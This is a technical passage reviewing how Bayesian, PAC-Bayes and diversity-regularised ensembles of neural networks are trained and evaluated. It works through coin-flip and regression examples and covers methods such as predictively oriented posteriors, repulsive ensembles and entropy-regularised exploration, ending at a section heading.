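The variational free energy adds a KL term to the average member loss, but weights that term by only 1/n per example. Suppose the two coin models are the only ones available and are equally likely under the prior. Keeping both models rather than one lowers the KL term by at most log 2, which is 0.007 per flip after 100 flips. Averaging their predictions would reduce the loss by 0.223 per flip, but the objective does not include this reduction.

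As a result, the posterior concentrates on a single model, and because the two models are equally wrong, chance determines which one. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 model by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, so the posterior predicts heads with a probability of almost 0.8. For a fair coin, the posterior gives one model more than 99% of the weight in 76% of all sequences of 100 flips and in 98% of sequences of 10,000 flips.

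Okanohara's F has a fixed temperature, so the weight of its entropy term does not shrink as the data grow. After the same 55 heads and 45 tails, the q that minimises F at T = 0.1 gives the 0.8 model 80% of the weight and the other model 20%. This is closer to a useful ensemble, but only because T = 0.1 happens to suit this example.

### Parameter entropy and predictive diversity

Entropy does not depend on what the configurations in q predict. Suppose a third configuration also predicts 0.8, because it is the same network with two hidden units swapped. All three configurations have an average loss of 0.916. An even split over all three has an entropy of 1.10 and predicts 0.6, with an ensemble loss of 0.714. An even split over the 0.2 model and one of the 0.8 models has an entropy of 0.69 and predicts 0.5, with an ensemble loss of 0.693. At every positive temperature, F is therefore lower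 for the three-way split, even though its ensemble loss is higher.

Real networks have many such copies. We can reorder 100 hidden units in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways, and every ordering computes the same function. Spreading q evenly over all these orderings can add as much as 364 nats of entropy but adds no predictive diversity.

Very small changes in parameters can also produce very different predictions. Take a classifier with one weight w that answers "yes" when wx is positive. If q is uniform over weights between −0.001 and 0.001, half of its models disagree with the other half on every input, and its entropy is log 0.002 ≈ −6.2. If q is uniform between 1 and 2, its entropy is higher, at 0, but all of its models agree on every input.

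In some simple models, predictive diversity does increase with parameter entropy. If each model predicts a Gaussian with mean θ and a fixed variance, a wider q always gives a wider combined prediction. For neural networks, the relation depends on where in parameter space q is spread out.

### When a mixture beats the best single model

A model class is misspecified if none of its configurations gives the true probabilities. The two-model coin class is misspecified, but adding the model "0.5" would fix this. The true probabilities have the lowest log loss on average, so no mixture can do better than a model that gives them. With few data, averaging models can still help because we don't yet know which one is right, but this benefit disappears as data accumulate.

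Misspecification alone does not make mixing useful either. In the earlier measurement example, every model predicts a Gaussian with variance 1 around its mean θ. If the measurements really have a variance of 4, we can reproduce their distribution exactly by mixing models whose means have a variance of 3, which lowers the log loss from 2.92 to 2.11. The Bayesian posterior after 1,000 measurements has a variance of only about 0.001, so averaging over it gives almost none of this improvement. But if the measurements really have a variance of ¼, a single model is already too wide and every mixture is at least as wide, so the best choice is one model even though all the models are wrong.

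McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, call the case with variance ¼ trivial misspecification. In non-trivial misspecification, some mixture beats every individual model, and when a mixture matches the truth exactly, they call this convex recovery. Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, proves that minimising the average member loss leads to the best committee only if no mixture beats the best individual model.

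### Masegosa's variance term

Masegosa keeps the average member loss but subtracts a term for disagreement. The term comes from the curvature of the logarithm. Let p be the probability that one model gives to an observation, and μ the average of these probabilities under q. By Taylor's theorem,

$$-\log p = -\log\mu - \frac{p-\mu}{\mu} + \frac{(p-\mu)^2}{2\xi^2},$$

where ξ lies between p and μ. When we average over q, the middle term vanishes, and the last term is at least Var(p)/(2m²), where m is the highest probability that any model in the class gives to the observation. So

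$$\text{ensemble loss} \;\le\; \text{average member loss} - \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{Var}_q\big(p(x\mid\theta)\big)}{2m_x^2}\right].$$

For the two coin models, the variance is 0.09 and m is 0.8, so the term is 0.070, about a third of the true saving of 0.223. A sharper version in the same paper gives 0.130. Adding a KL term turns either version into a PAC-Bayes bound on the ensemble loss, and Masegosa trains models by minimising this bound.

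Masegosa tested this on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with small networks of 20 hidden units, which either classified the images or predicted the lower half of an image from the upper half. The variance term usually improved the test loss, and the sharper version improved it further. The exception was CIFAR-10 classification, where none of the variational methods beat a single ordinary network. He attributes this to the prior or the mean-field approximation.

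In the ensemble experiments, all members started from the same weights and saw the same mini-batches. Without the variance term they would have stayed identical, so the improvement over a single network must have come from that term. But most ensembles start from different random weights, and these experiments do not show how much the term would improve them.

The bound requires probabilities to have an upper limit. Class probabilities cannot exceed 1, but the density of a Gaussian can grow without limit as its variance shrinks, and then the variance term vanishes. *Loss function based second-order Jensen inequality* (2021) proposes a correction, called "loss repulsion", based on the variance of the models' losses instead of their probabilities.

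### Averaging a few models inside the loss

Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2020), in *PAC$^m$-Bayes*, approach the ensemble loss more directly. They draw m models from q, average the probabilities that these models give to an observation, and only then take the logarithm. Their objective is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m\sim q}\left[\log\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m p(x_i\mid\theta_j)\right] + \frac{1}{\beta n}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi),$$

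where β is an inverse temperature. With m = 1 and β = 1, this is the variational free energy per example. As m grows, the first term falls towards the ensemble loss. The change can take one line of code, since variational methods often draw several models per step anyway and average their log-likelihoods.

For the coin with m = 2, half of the draws contain the same model twice and have a loss of 0.916. The other half contain both models and have a loss of 0.693, so the average is 0.805. The table compares the objectives, without their KL terms, for an even split between the two models. If q puts all its weight on one model, every objective equals 0.916.

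| First term of the objective | Value | Saving from keeping both models |
|---|---|---|
| Average member loss | 0.916 | 0 |
| Masegosa, simple version | 0.846 | 0.070 |
| Morningstar and colleagues, m = 2 | 0.805 | 0.112 |
| Masegosa, sharper version | 0.786 | 0.130 |
| Morningstar and colleagues, m = 10 | 0.712 | 0.204 |
| Ensemble loss | 0.693 | 0.223 |

Morningstar and colleagues trained small networks on three synthetic regression tasks, each with 10,000 points and a deliberately wrong noise model. One model understated the noise, another assumed constant noise where it varied, and the last assumed a single peak where the data had two. The KL divergences between the true distribution and the learned predictions were:

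| Task | Variational free energy | Masegosa's sharper bound | PACᵐ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise understated | 46.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Noise varies | 20.33 | 1.16 | 0.03 |
| Two peaks | 14.21 | 11.57 | 0.15 |

In the task with two peaks, q was a single-peaked Gaussian over the weights, but the combined prediction had two peaks. The shape of q is again a poor guide to the shape of the predictions. The tasks were chosen to make ordinary inference fail, so the size of the improvement does not carry over to models that fit well.

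The results were less clear-cut on real images, where the networks predicted the lower half of a picture. The test loss improved quickly at first as m rose, then levelled off or got worse as m approached the batch size. Noisier gradients may explain this. Another possible cause is a term in the theoretical guarantee that does not depend on q but can grow with m.

### Predictively oriented posteriors

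McLatchie and colleagues go all the way to the ensemble loss. Their predictively oriented (PrO) posterior is the q that minimises

$$\frac{\lambda_n}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n S(P_q, x_i) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi),$$

where P_q is the averaged prediction, S is a loss for probabilistic predictions such as log loss, and λₙ sets the weight of the data. With log loss and λₙ = n, this is the PACᵐ objective with β = 1 and unlimited m. After 55 heads and 45 tails, it gives the 0.8 model 58% of the weight and the 0.2 model 42%, so the predicted probability of heads is 0.55. The Bayesian posterior predicted 0.8.

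To sample from the PrO posterior, the researchers run many interacting copies of the model using noisy gradient descent. In ordinary Langevin sampling with log loss, each example moves a model by the gradient of the probability the model assigns to it, divided by that probability. The PrO version divides by the average probability across all copies instead. An example that one copy predicts badly therefore moves that copy little if the other copies predict it well, so different copies can specialise in different parts of the data.

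McLatchie and colleagues prove that, with enough independent data and under some regularity conditions, the PrO posterior predicts strictly better than Bayesian or loss-based alternatives whenever the misspecification is non-trivial. Its excess loss over the best possible mixture shrinks roughly like log n/√n, where n is the number of data points. If the model class contains the truth, the PrO posterior concentrates on the right model, as the others do, and the difference in predictive performance is small.

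One of their experiments is a two-dimensional version of the coin example. They scattered 1,000 points over a square, labeling every point in the top left quadrant 0, every point in the bottom right quadrant 1, and the rest by coin flip. A logistic regression can draw only one straight boundary. The Bayesian posterior concentrated on one such boundary, so it made confident predictions even where the labels were random. The PrO posterior kept several boundaries. For example, one model can split the square vertically and another horizontally. These two models agree in the quadrants with fixed labels and disagree in the other two, so their average gives exactly the right label probabilities.

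In a larger test, they used a regression with 21 parameters to predict the redshift of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars from five measurements of colour and brightness. The redshifts have a long tail that a Gaussian model cannot represent. The Bayesian intervals were too narrow at nominal levels above 90%. The PrO intervals covered the data much better, and PrO also had a lower test log loss.

These models are tiny by deep learning standards. The researchers say that simple versions of their sampler are infeasible in high dimensions and need careful tuning. They also object that Masegosa's method and PACᵐ approximate both the objective and q, so the PrO guarantees do not apply to them. But those approximations make the older methods usable for neural networks.

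Much of the work since then has aimed to reduce the computation required. *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (2026) gives a fast approximate update for systems whose hidden state changes over time. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximation whose density we can calculate at any point, so we can use standard sampling methods. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2026) extends the idea to distributions over functions. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (January 2026) is an applied study that turned to a prediction-oriented method after finding that generalised Bayesian methods do not reliably correct the uncertainty of a wrong model.

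### The Bayesian defence

A Bayesian can reply that the posterior in the coin example is correct given its assumptions, and that the mistake was to rule out 0.5. If we knew that the probability of heads was either 0.2 or 0.8, 55 heads in 100 flips would favour 0.8 by about a million to one.

After Pedro Domingos found that Bayesian averaging did worse than other ways of combining models, Minka (2002) argued in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* that Bayesian averaging is "soft model selection". It assumes that a single model generated all the data, and its weights express uncertainty about which one. In Minka's view, other methods of combining models work because they enlarge the set of hypotheses.

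We can enlarge the set by letting the probability of heads be 0.2 + 0.6w, with a uniform prior on w between 0 and 1. As the flips accumulate, the posterior concentrates on w = 0.5, which gives the correct probability of heads, 0.5. When the model class is adequate, we want the posterior to concentrate, and McLatchie and colleagues agree.

In practice, it is hard to find an adequate class. A mixture with ten components has about ten times as many parameters as a single component, and Morningstar and colleagues note that mixtures are hard to fit. Stacking, an older compromise, chooses the weights of several fitted models by how well their combination predicts held-out data. *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) compares stacking with Bayesian averaging.

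The PrO posterior avoids the need for a larger model, but its q is harder to interpret. McLatchie and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to 5,988 putts by professional golfers, with distance to the hole as the only input. The PrO posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks, and they suggest that there may be two groups of golfers. These data can't be used to tell whether there are, because each putt is a single success or failure, so a mixture of two curves predicts exactly the same outcomes as one curve with their average height. A single group whose success rate does not follow a logistic curve would produce the same result. The two peaks are good evidence that the logistic model is wrong, but weak evidence that two groups of golfers are the reason.

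Committees fitted to single predictions can also do badly on several predictions at once. *Evaluating model ensembles* describes an ensemble whose combined predictions are good at each of two inputs but imply a correlation between the two answers that need not exist. Likewise, if one member of the coin committee generates all the flips, two flips in a row match with probability 0.68 instead of the true 0.5. The committee's log loss for a single flip is the ideal 0.693, but its loss for a sequence of 100 flips is about 0.87 per flip, not much better than its members' 0.916.

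## Training ensembles with a diversity term: methods and results

Adding a diversity term to training usually improves ensembles of small networks but often harms ensembles of large classifiers. Training the networks independently, without this term, remains a strong baseline, partly because an average of large, separately trained networks behaves much like a single, even larger network. For the same reason, disagreement among these networks is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty.

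### Deep ensembles

Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues popularised deep ensembles in 2017. The method trains several copies of one network on the same data, each with its own random starting weights and mini-batch order, and averages their predictions. Training does not reward the copies for being different. In *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021) attribute the differences between copies to the random starting weights, mini-batch noise, and the number of local minima that training can reach.

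Networks that fit their training data perfectly all agree on those data but can still disagree on new data. Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa (2021) point out in *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles* that this is enough for an ensemble to help, because only disagreement on new data can reduce the test loss.

The starting weights largely determine which solutions the ensemble contains. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, prove this for gradient descent without mini-batch noise. The fraction of members that reach each local minimum equals the probability of starting in its basin, the region from which gradient descent leads to that minimum. Suppose a model has one parameter with a starting value drawn from N(0, 1), and a ridge at 0.5 separates two basins. Then 69% of the members end up in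 the left basin, even if the right one is much deeper. At a low temperature, the Gibbs distribution would put nearly all its probability in the deeper basin. So a deep ensemble is generally neither a sample from the Bayesian posterior nor a minimiser of F.

### Penalising agreement during training

Negative correlation learning, which Yong Liu and Xin Yao proposed in 1999, trains all the members of an ensemble together. Each member's loss includes a penalty equal to its own deviation from the average prediction times the sum of the other members' deviations. If two models predict 8 and 14, their deviations from 11 are −3 and 3, so each has a penalty of −9, which lowers its loss. Deviations from an average sum to zero, so the penalty equals the negative of the member's squared deviation.

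With squared error, this amounts to rewarding the ambiguity that Krogh and Vedelsby defined. If β is the weight of the reward, the objective is

$$\text{average member loss} - \beta\times\text{diversity} = (1-\beta)\times\text{average member loss} + \beta\times\text{ensemble loss}.$$

At β = 0 the members train independently, and at β = 1 they train jointly on the loss of their averaged prediction f̄. In between, for a target y, the gradient with respect to member i's prediction fᵢ is proportional to (1 − β)(fᵢ − y) + β(f̄ − y), a mixture of the member's own error and the ensemble's. Suppose the target is 10, two models start with predictions of 8 and 14, and gradient descent can adjust those predictions directly.

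| β | Error for the model at 8 | Error for the model at 14 | Final predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | +4 | 10 and 10 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | +2.5 | 10 and 10 |
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 7 and 13 |

Training lowers a prediction when the error is positive. Because the ensemble's average is too high, training at β = 1 moves the first model from 8 to 7, further from the right answer. The average ends up exactly right, but both models are wrong by 3.

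### How jointly trained members fake diversity

Joint training does worse in practice than independent training, even though it directly minimizes the ensemble loss, which is what users care about. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on ImageNet, using eight architectures and ensembles of three to ten networks. Independent training was more accurate every time, by 4 to 14 percentage points. Five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% when trained independently and 62.7% when trained jointly.

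They attribute this to what they call learner collusion. Suppose two networks both predict 11 when the right answer is 10. The average member loss is 1, the diversity is 0 and the ensemble loss is 1. If every prediction of one network rises by 5 and every prediction of the other falls by 5, they predict 16 and 6, which raises the average member loss to 26 and the diversity to 25. The offsets cancel, so the ensemble still predicts 11 and its loss is still 1, despite the added diversity.

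With squared error, an offset of c in opposite directions adds (1 − β)c² to the objective. At β = 0.5, the offset of 5 adds 12.5, so training removes it. At β = 1 it adds nothing, so the objective doesn't push training to remove it. Above 1, larger offsets always lower the objective, so it has no minimum. Jeffares and colleagues prove that this happens for any loss that can grow without limit. The word "collusion" suggests more purpose than the mechanism requires, since at β = 1 the objective only stops opposing the offsets.

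Jeffares and colleagues looked for signs of this in regression on four tabular datasets. As β approached 1, diversity on the test data rose sharply, often far above the ensemble's squared error. Subtracting each member's constant offset removed about half of the diversity at β = 1. Dropping some members at random also raised the error much more near β = 1 than at lower β. In the earlier example with 16 and 6, dropping the second network raises the squared error from 1 to 36.

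Constant offsets also cancel on new inputs, so they can't explain poor test results by themselves. Offsets that vary with the input are a more likely cause, because training only makes them cancel on the training examples. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the gap between training and test loss was larger for jointly trained ensembles. Test results mostly suffered as β approached 1, so partial joint training may still be useful.

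### A repulsive force between members

Another approach makes members push each other away directly. D'Angelo and Fortuin measure the similarity of two members by k(θᵢ, θⱼ) = exp(−‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖²/h), where h sets how far the force reaches. The similarity is 1 for identical members and falls towards 0 with distance. Each training step is then

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \varepsilon\left(\nabla\log p(\theta_i\mid D) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{\theta_i} k(\theta_i,\theta_j)}{\sum_j k(\theta_i,\theta_j)}\right),$$

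where ε is the step size. The first term moves the member towards higher posterior probability, as ordinary training with weight decay does. The denominator is a smoothed count of the members near θᵢ, so the fraction estimates the slope of log q. Subtracting it moves the member to a less crowded place. This is the velocity −∇(Φ + T log q) from Okanohara's model at T = 1, with the prior included in Φ. Repulsion thus replaces the random noise of Langevin dynamics with a force that has the same average effect.

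Suppose two members fit one parameter whose posterior is N(0, 1). Without repulsion, both end up at 0. With h = 1, they settle at about −0.52 and 0.52, where the repulsion balances the pull towards 0. Their standard deviation is 0.52, compared with 1 for the posterior, so their spread still understates the uncertainty. With h = 2 or more, the repulsion is too weak at short distances and both return to 0. The method matches the posterior only in the limit of many members, when the density estimate becomes exact.

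Networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units make the same predictions, but the force between their weights can be almost zero. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also define a version in function space. It compares the members' predictions on a batch of training inputs to calculate a force on those predictions, then uses the chain rule to convert that force into a weight update.

On a small regression problem with a gap between two clusters of data, independent training and repulsion between weights both underestimated the uncertainty in the gap. Repulsion between functions came close to the result from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the slow reference method.

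Results on images were less clear:

- On FashionMNIST, independent networks were 91.1% accurate and the repulsive ensembles 91.2% to 91.3%. D'Angelo and Fortuin also tested how well the uncertainty of the predictions separated clothing from handwritten digits, which the networks had not seen. The score, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.958 to about 0.97 with repulsion between functions.
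- On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-32 networks, repulsion between weights made little difference to accuracy (85.6% to 85.9%, against 85.6%). Repulsion between functions reduced it to about 84.8%. It also lowered the score for detecting unfamiliar images from 0.843 to about 0.79, although the score rose slightly when the members' disagreement was the signal.

Repulsion may still help to approximate the posterior, since repulsive ensembles needed little or no cooling in Cheng and colleagues' comparison.

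### Noise, repulsion and independence in one free energy

Members can also spread out through noise. Wild and colleagues add Langevin noise to every update of every member and keep the end point of each run. They call the result a deep Langevin ensemble. They then show that independent, noisy and repulsive ensembles all follow the steepest descent of one free energy, in the Wasserstein sense that Jordan and colleagues introduced:

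$$\mathbb{E}_q[V(\theta)] + \frac{\lambda_1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\kappa(\theta,\theta')\big] - \lambda_2 H[q].$$

V is the loss, adjusted for the prior if there is one. The middle term is the average similarity κ of two members drawn independently from q, so lowering it pushes members apart. The last term is the entropy, with λ₂ as the temperature. With λ₁ = 0 and no prior, the expression is F.

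| Method | Similarity term λ₁ | Entropy term λ₂ | Where the members end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0 | 0 | Local minima, in proportions that depend on the starting weights |
| Deep Langevin ensemble | 0 | Positive | Gibbs distribution |
| Deep repulsive Langevin ensemble | Positive | Positive | A unique minimiser with no known formula |

Independent training therefore corresponds to minimising average member loss without an entropy term. That objective often has many minimisers. If two configurations both have the lowest loss, 0.1, every way of splitting the probability between them has an average loss of 0.1. Adding an entropy term at any positive temperature makes the even split the best of these. In general, the entropy term makes the objective strictly convex in q, so it has at most one minimiser.

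D'Angelo and Fortuin use repulsion to estimate the entropy term, so their target is still the posterior. Wild and colleagues add repulsion to the entropy term, as part of a second measure of distance from the prior, so their target is a different distribution. They prove that members of the repulsive Langevin ensemble converge to this distribution as both the number of members and the training time go to infinity, but they have no result on how long this takes.

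The regularised methods did not consistently predict better than independent training. Wild and colleagues compared the three methods on eight standard regression datasets by average negative log-likelihood on test data. Independent training was best on three datasets, the Langevin ensemble on three and the repulsive Langevin ensemble on two.

They attribute this to the small number of members. In a toy example, they trained 20 members on a one-parameter loss with 2,000 local minima, and 16 ended up alone in a basin. Repulsion has little effect when the members are already far apart, and moderate noise only moves each member around inside its basin, so all three methods found nearly the same solutions. This could explain why the methods might perform alike, but some of the differences on real data were large. On a protein dataset, the test loss was 11.2 for independent training and 43.2 for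 the Langevin ensemble, so the noise changed the predictions and made them much worse.

### Diversity helps small networks and harms large ones

Ortega and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks with a PAC-Bayes objective that rewards diversity, based on Masegosa's variance term. The objective lowered the test loss of a one-layer network on wine-quality data and of LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With the larger ResNet20, it did about as well as independent training or worse.

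They had a theoretical reason to expect this, because their measure of diversity can never exceed the average member loss. If the networks' average training loss is 0.01, the diversity reward on the training data is at most 0.01 and hardly affects training. The small networks kept a substantial training loss, so the reward could be larger.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. They trained 574 ensembles on four image datasets, with three members per ensemble on ImageNet and four on the other datasets. They used four diversity terms and varied the strength of each, including negative strengths that rewarded agreement between members.

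| | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding diversity | Improved 73% of 86 ensembles | Harmed 61% of 134, with no significant change in another 29% |
| Rewarding agreement | Harmed 56% of 82 ensembles | Similar or better results in 74% of 149 |

The small networks were LeNet and ResNet 8, and the large ones included ResNet 18 and DenseNet. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three independently trained ResNet 18 networks reached 71.49% accuracy. Training with one of the diversity terms, which was the same as the reward with weight β above, reduced this to 71.10% at β = 0.5 and 70.16% at β = 0.9.

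Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to the confident, correct predictions that large classifiers make on most images. If two networks each give the correct class a probability of 0.99, the ensemble's log loss is 0.010. If a diversity reward lowers one of those probabilities to 0.60, the average falls to 0.795 and the log loss rises to 0.229. In regression, one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. In classification, no probability can exceed 1, so the other network cannot make up for the lost confidence.

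A diversity term that created disagreement only on images the ensemble would otherwise get wrong could avoid this, but Abe and colleagues found that the tested terms did not work that way. An independently trained ensemble would have correctly classified most of the images on which those terms produced the most disagreement. Their explanation also predicts that diversity is less harmful in regression, and large regression ensembles benefited from it in their tests.

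Diversity can also come from combining different architectures, which need not make any member worse. Abe and colleagues assembled more than a thousand ensembles, using both existing trained networks and networks they trained independently. Among ensembles with equally good members, those that mixed architectures did slightly better. But the best ensembles consisted of the best individual networks, which made very similar predictions. The best random forests, which average many decision trees, were by contrast the most diverse ones.

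### Whether an ensemble beats one larger network

An ensemble of five networks has five times as many parameters as one network, so a single network five times as large is a fairer comparison. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) makes this comparison for random-feature models, which are simplified neural networks whose hidden layer keeps its random starting values while training adjusts only the output weights. If there are more hidden units than training examples, many settings of the output weights fit the data exactly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest norm.

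Dern and colleagues prove that the prediction of such a model equals that of an infinitely wide model plus an error that depends on the random features and averages to zero. Averaging the predictions of infinitely many models therefore gives exactly the infinitely wide model's prediction. Adding hidden units to a single model also shrinks this error.

With 12 training examples, averaging five models of 200 hidden units each gives almost as low a variance as using one model with 1,000 units. If the random features are Gaussian, the variance of a model's prediction is proportional to 1/(D − N − 1), where D is the number of hidden units and N the number of training examples. For N = 12 and D = 200, this factor is 1/187, and averaging five models divides it by five, to 0.00107. For a single model with 1,000 units, the factor is 1/987, or 0.00101.

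In the experiments, as the theory predicted, ensembles of ordinary neural networks trained on 12,000 housing records had about the same test error as single networks with the same total number of parameters. The theorem fails for underparameterised random-feature models, which have fewer hidden units than training examples. Ensembling these models smooths their predictions as weight decay would, an effect that adding width does not have.

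Someone who already has five trained networks can still gain by averaging them. The theorem covers only models whose hidden layer is not trained, and the experiments with fully trained networks were small. None of the experiments in this section involved language models. As Sadrtdinov and colleagues note, large foundation models typically cannot fit all their training data, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them.

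### Measured uncertainty shrinks as models grow

Dern and colleagues' result changes how to interpret disagreement between ensemble members. If every member is the infinitely wide model plus a random error, their variance measures how much the prediction would change if the network became infinitely wide. In the example, doubling the number of hidden units from 200 to 400 on the same data cuts the variance by about half. For Gaussian features, the variance is still proportional to the Bayesian uncertainty of the infinitely wide model, so it ranks inputs by uncertainty correctly. But the variance goes to zero as the width grows, while the Bayesian uncertainty does not. For rectified linear units, which are common in practice, the ranking can also be wrong.

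Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, shows the same collapse by grouping separately trained networks. Suppose the networks' estimates of an event's probability have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Their disagreement, measured as the average KL divergence from the combined prediction, is about 0.08. If we compare averages over groups of four networks, the standard deviation falls to 0.1 and the disagreement to about 0.02. As the groups grow, the disagreement between them approaches zero. The total disagreement among the networks stays the same, but almost all of it is then within the groups, where comparing group averages can't detect it.

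Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of different sizes. As the groups grew, the measured uncertainty fell and became slightly worse at detecting images of house numbers, which were not in the training data. He then trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST, using networks of increasing width. The wider networks disagreed less, with about the same accuracy. Here, however, detection of unfamiliar images improved slightly, so lower uncertainty does not always make detection worse.

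Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network is an implicit ensemble, since each layer averages over many units. To test this, he searched a single wide network for ten subnetworks that each classified well. These subnetworks showed most of the disagreement found among ten separately trained networks. Kirsch presents this result as consistent with his hypothesis but not as proof. The search explicitly rewarded the subnetworks for being different, which weakens the evidence.

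### A loss that creates disagreement on purpose

In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) propose that a measure of uncertainty about the model should fall as the training data grow. It should also rise as the model becomes more flexible, because more configurations then fit the data. They tested both requirements with ensembles of ten networks on three image datasets, varying training set size and network width. For deep ensembles, a larger training set lowered uncertainty in 100% of the comparisons on MNIST but only 42% on CIFAR-10. Wider networks had higher uncertainty in at most 17% of the comparisons on any dataset.

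Their remedy, the conflictual loss, gives each network a favourite class. For a network that favours class c, the loss on an image x with label y is

$$-\log P(y\mid x) - \lambda\log P(c\mid x), \qquad \lambda = 0.05.$$

This amounts to adding one fake example of a network's favoured class for every twenty real examples. With ten classes and ten networks, each network favours a different class. With little data, these slight biases are enough to make the networks disagree.

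With this loss, larger training sets lowered the uncertainty in at least 97% of the comparisons, and wider networks raised it in at least 96%. Accuracy was slightly higher than for deep ensembles on all three datasets. The score for detecting unfamiliar images improved from 0.69 to 0.74 on CIFAR-10 but fell from 0.88 to 0.86 on MNIST.

Passing both tests does not make the measured uncertainty a good estimate of what the data leave unknown, because the number of fake examples grows with the number of real ones and their influence never disappears. Suppose the label of an image is certain and the networks minimise their loss exactly. The network that favours the right class gives it a probability of 1. Each of the other nine gives it 1/1.05, or about 95%, and gives its own favourite class about 5%. The measured uncertainty is then about 0.10 nats, and more data would not reduce it. On MNIST,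 the measured uncertainty averaged 0.245 across all the sizes tested, compared with 0.014 for deep ensembles, so the fake examples may account for a substantial part of the 0.245.

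## Exploration and exploitation: entropy bonuses and information gain

Anyone who chooses repeatedly among uncertain options has to decide when to take the option that looks best (exploitation) and when to try another to learn more about it (exploration). Several approaches to this problem use free energies, but their entropy terms have different effects. An entropy bonus on actions keeps choices varied, whether or not they are informative, while information gain favours the most informative choices. If q is a belief, the entropy term in F rewards staying uncertain, which is nearly the opposite of rewarding information gain.

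### Exponential weights

Exponential weights is a method for choosing among N options when their losses may follow any pattern at all. In each round, the learner spreads its weight over the options and then sees the loss of every option, a number between 0 and 1. Its weights w minimise

$$\sum_i w_i L_i + \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,w_1),$$

where Lᵢ is the total loss of option i so far, w₁ holds the starting weights and η is a learning rate. This is the free energy with a prior at T = 1/η, so the solution is a Gibbs distribution. To get from one round to the next, the learner multiplies each weight by exp(−η × latest loss) and rescales the weights to sum to 1.

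The regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single option in hindsight. We can bound it with the tools of the PAC-Bayes proof. By Hoeffding's lemma, the learner's expected loss in a round exceeds the rise in the minimum free energy by at most η/8. Over n rounds, its total loss is therefore at most the final minimum free energy plus ηn/8. That minimum can't exceed the free energy of putting all the weight on the best option, which is the option's loss plus ln N/η if the starting weights are equal. So

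$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta n}{8}, \qquad\text{or}\quad \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,n\ln N}\quad\text{at the best }\eta.$$

With 10 options and 1,000 rounds, the best η is about 0.136 and the regret is at most about 34, or 0.034 per round.

A learner that always picks the option with the lowest total loss so far has no such guarantee. Suppose two options have losses of 0.5 and 0 in the first round, and their losses then alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0). After the first round, this learner always picks the option that is about to lose 1, so it loses about 999 in 1,000 rounds, while sticking with either option loses about 500. Exponential weights loses at most 19 more than the better option.

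The spread of the weights protects the learner from committing too early. It isn't exploration, because the learner sees every loss whatever it chooses.

### Entropy bonuses on actions

We usually see only the result of the action we chose. A simple way to keep trying the others is to sample actions from a Gibbs distribution, with estimated rewards in place of negative losses. Estimated rewards of 1.0 and 0.5 at T = 0.25 give weights of e⁴ and e², or probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. This distribution maximizes expected reward plus T times entropy.

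If we keep T fixed, this rule never stops exploring. Even when the estimates are exactly right, its expected regret is 0.12 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06 per round, or about 600 over 10,000 rounds. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, prove that regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes for agents that choose actions this way at any fixed temperature. The rule also ignores how well we know each option, so an option with an estimated reward of 0.5 gets the same probability after two tries as after two thousand.

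Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning extends the idea to sequences of actions. The agent maximises the sum, over all steps, of its reward plus T times the entropy of its action choice. At T = 0.25, a situation with ten interchangeable actions worth 0.5 each has a value of 0.5 + 0.25 × ln 10 ≈ 1.08, so the agent prefers it to a situation with a single action worth 1.0, which has the higher reward. As with duplicate networks in F, entropy counts the alternatives even if they don't differ in any way that matters.

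The best-known algorithm of this kind is soft actor-critic, which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018. It trains one network to choose actions (the actor) and another to estimate future reward plus entropy (the critic). A version from later that year adjusts the temperature T automatically to meet a constraint, as in Jaynes's dice problem. The user sets a minimum entropy, and T rises when the policy's entropy is below that minimum and falls when it is above.

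### A cooling schedule from thermodynamics

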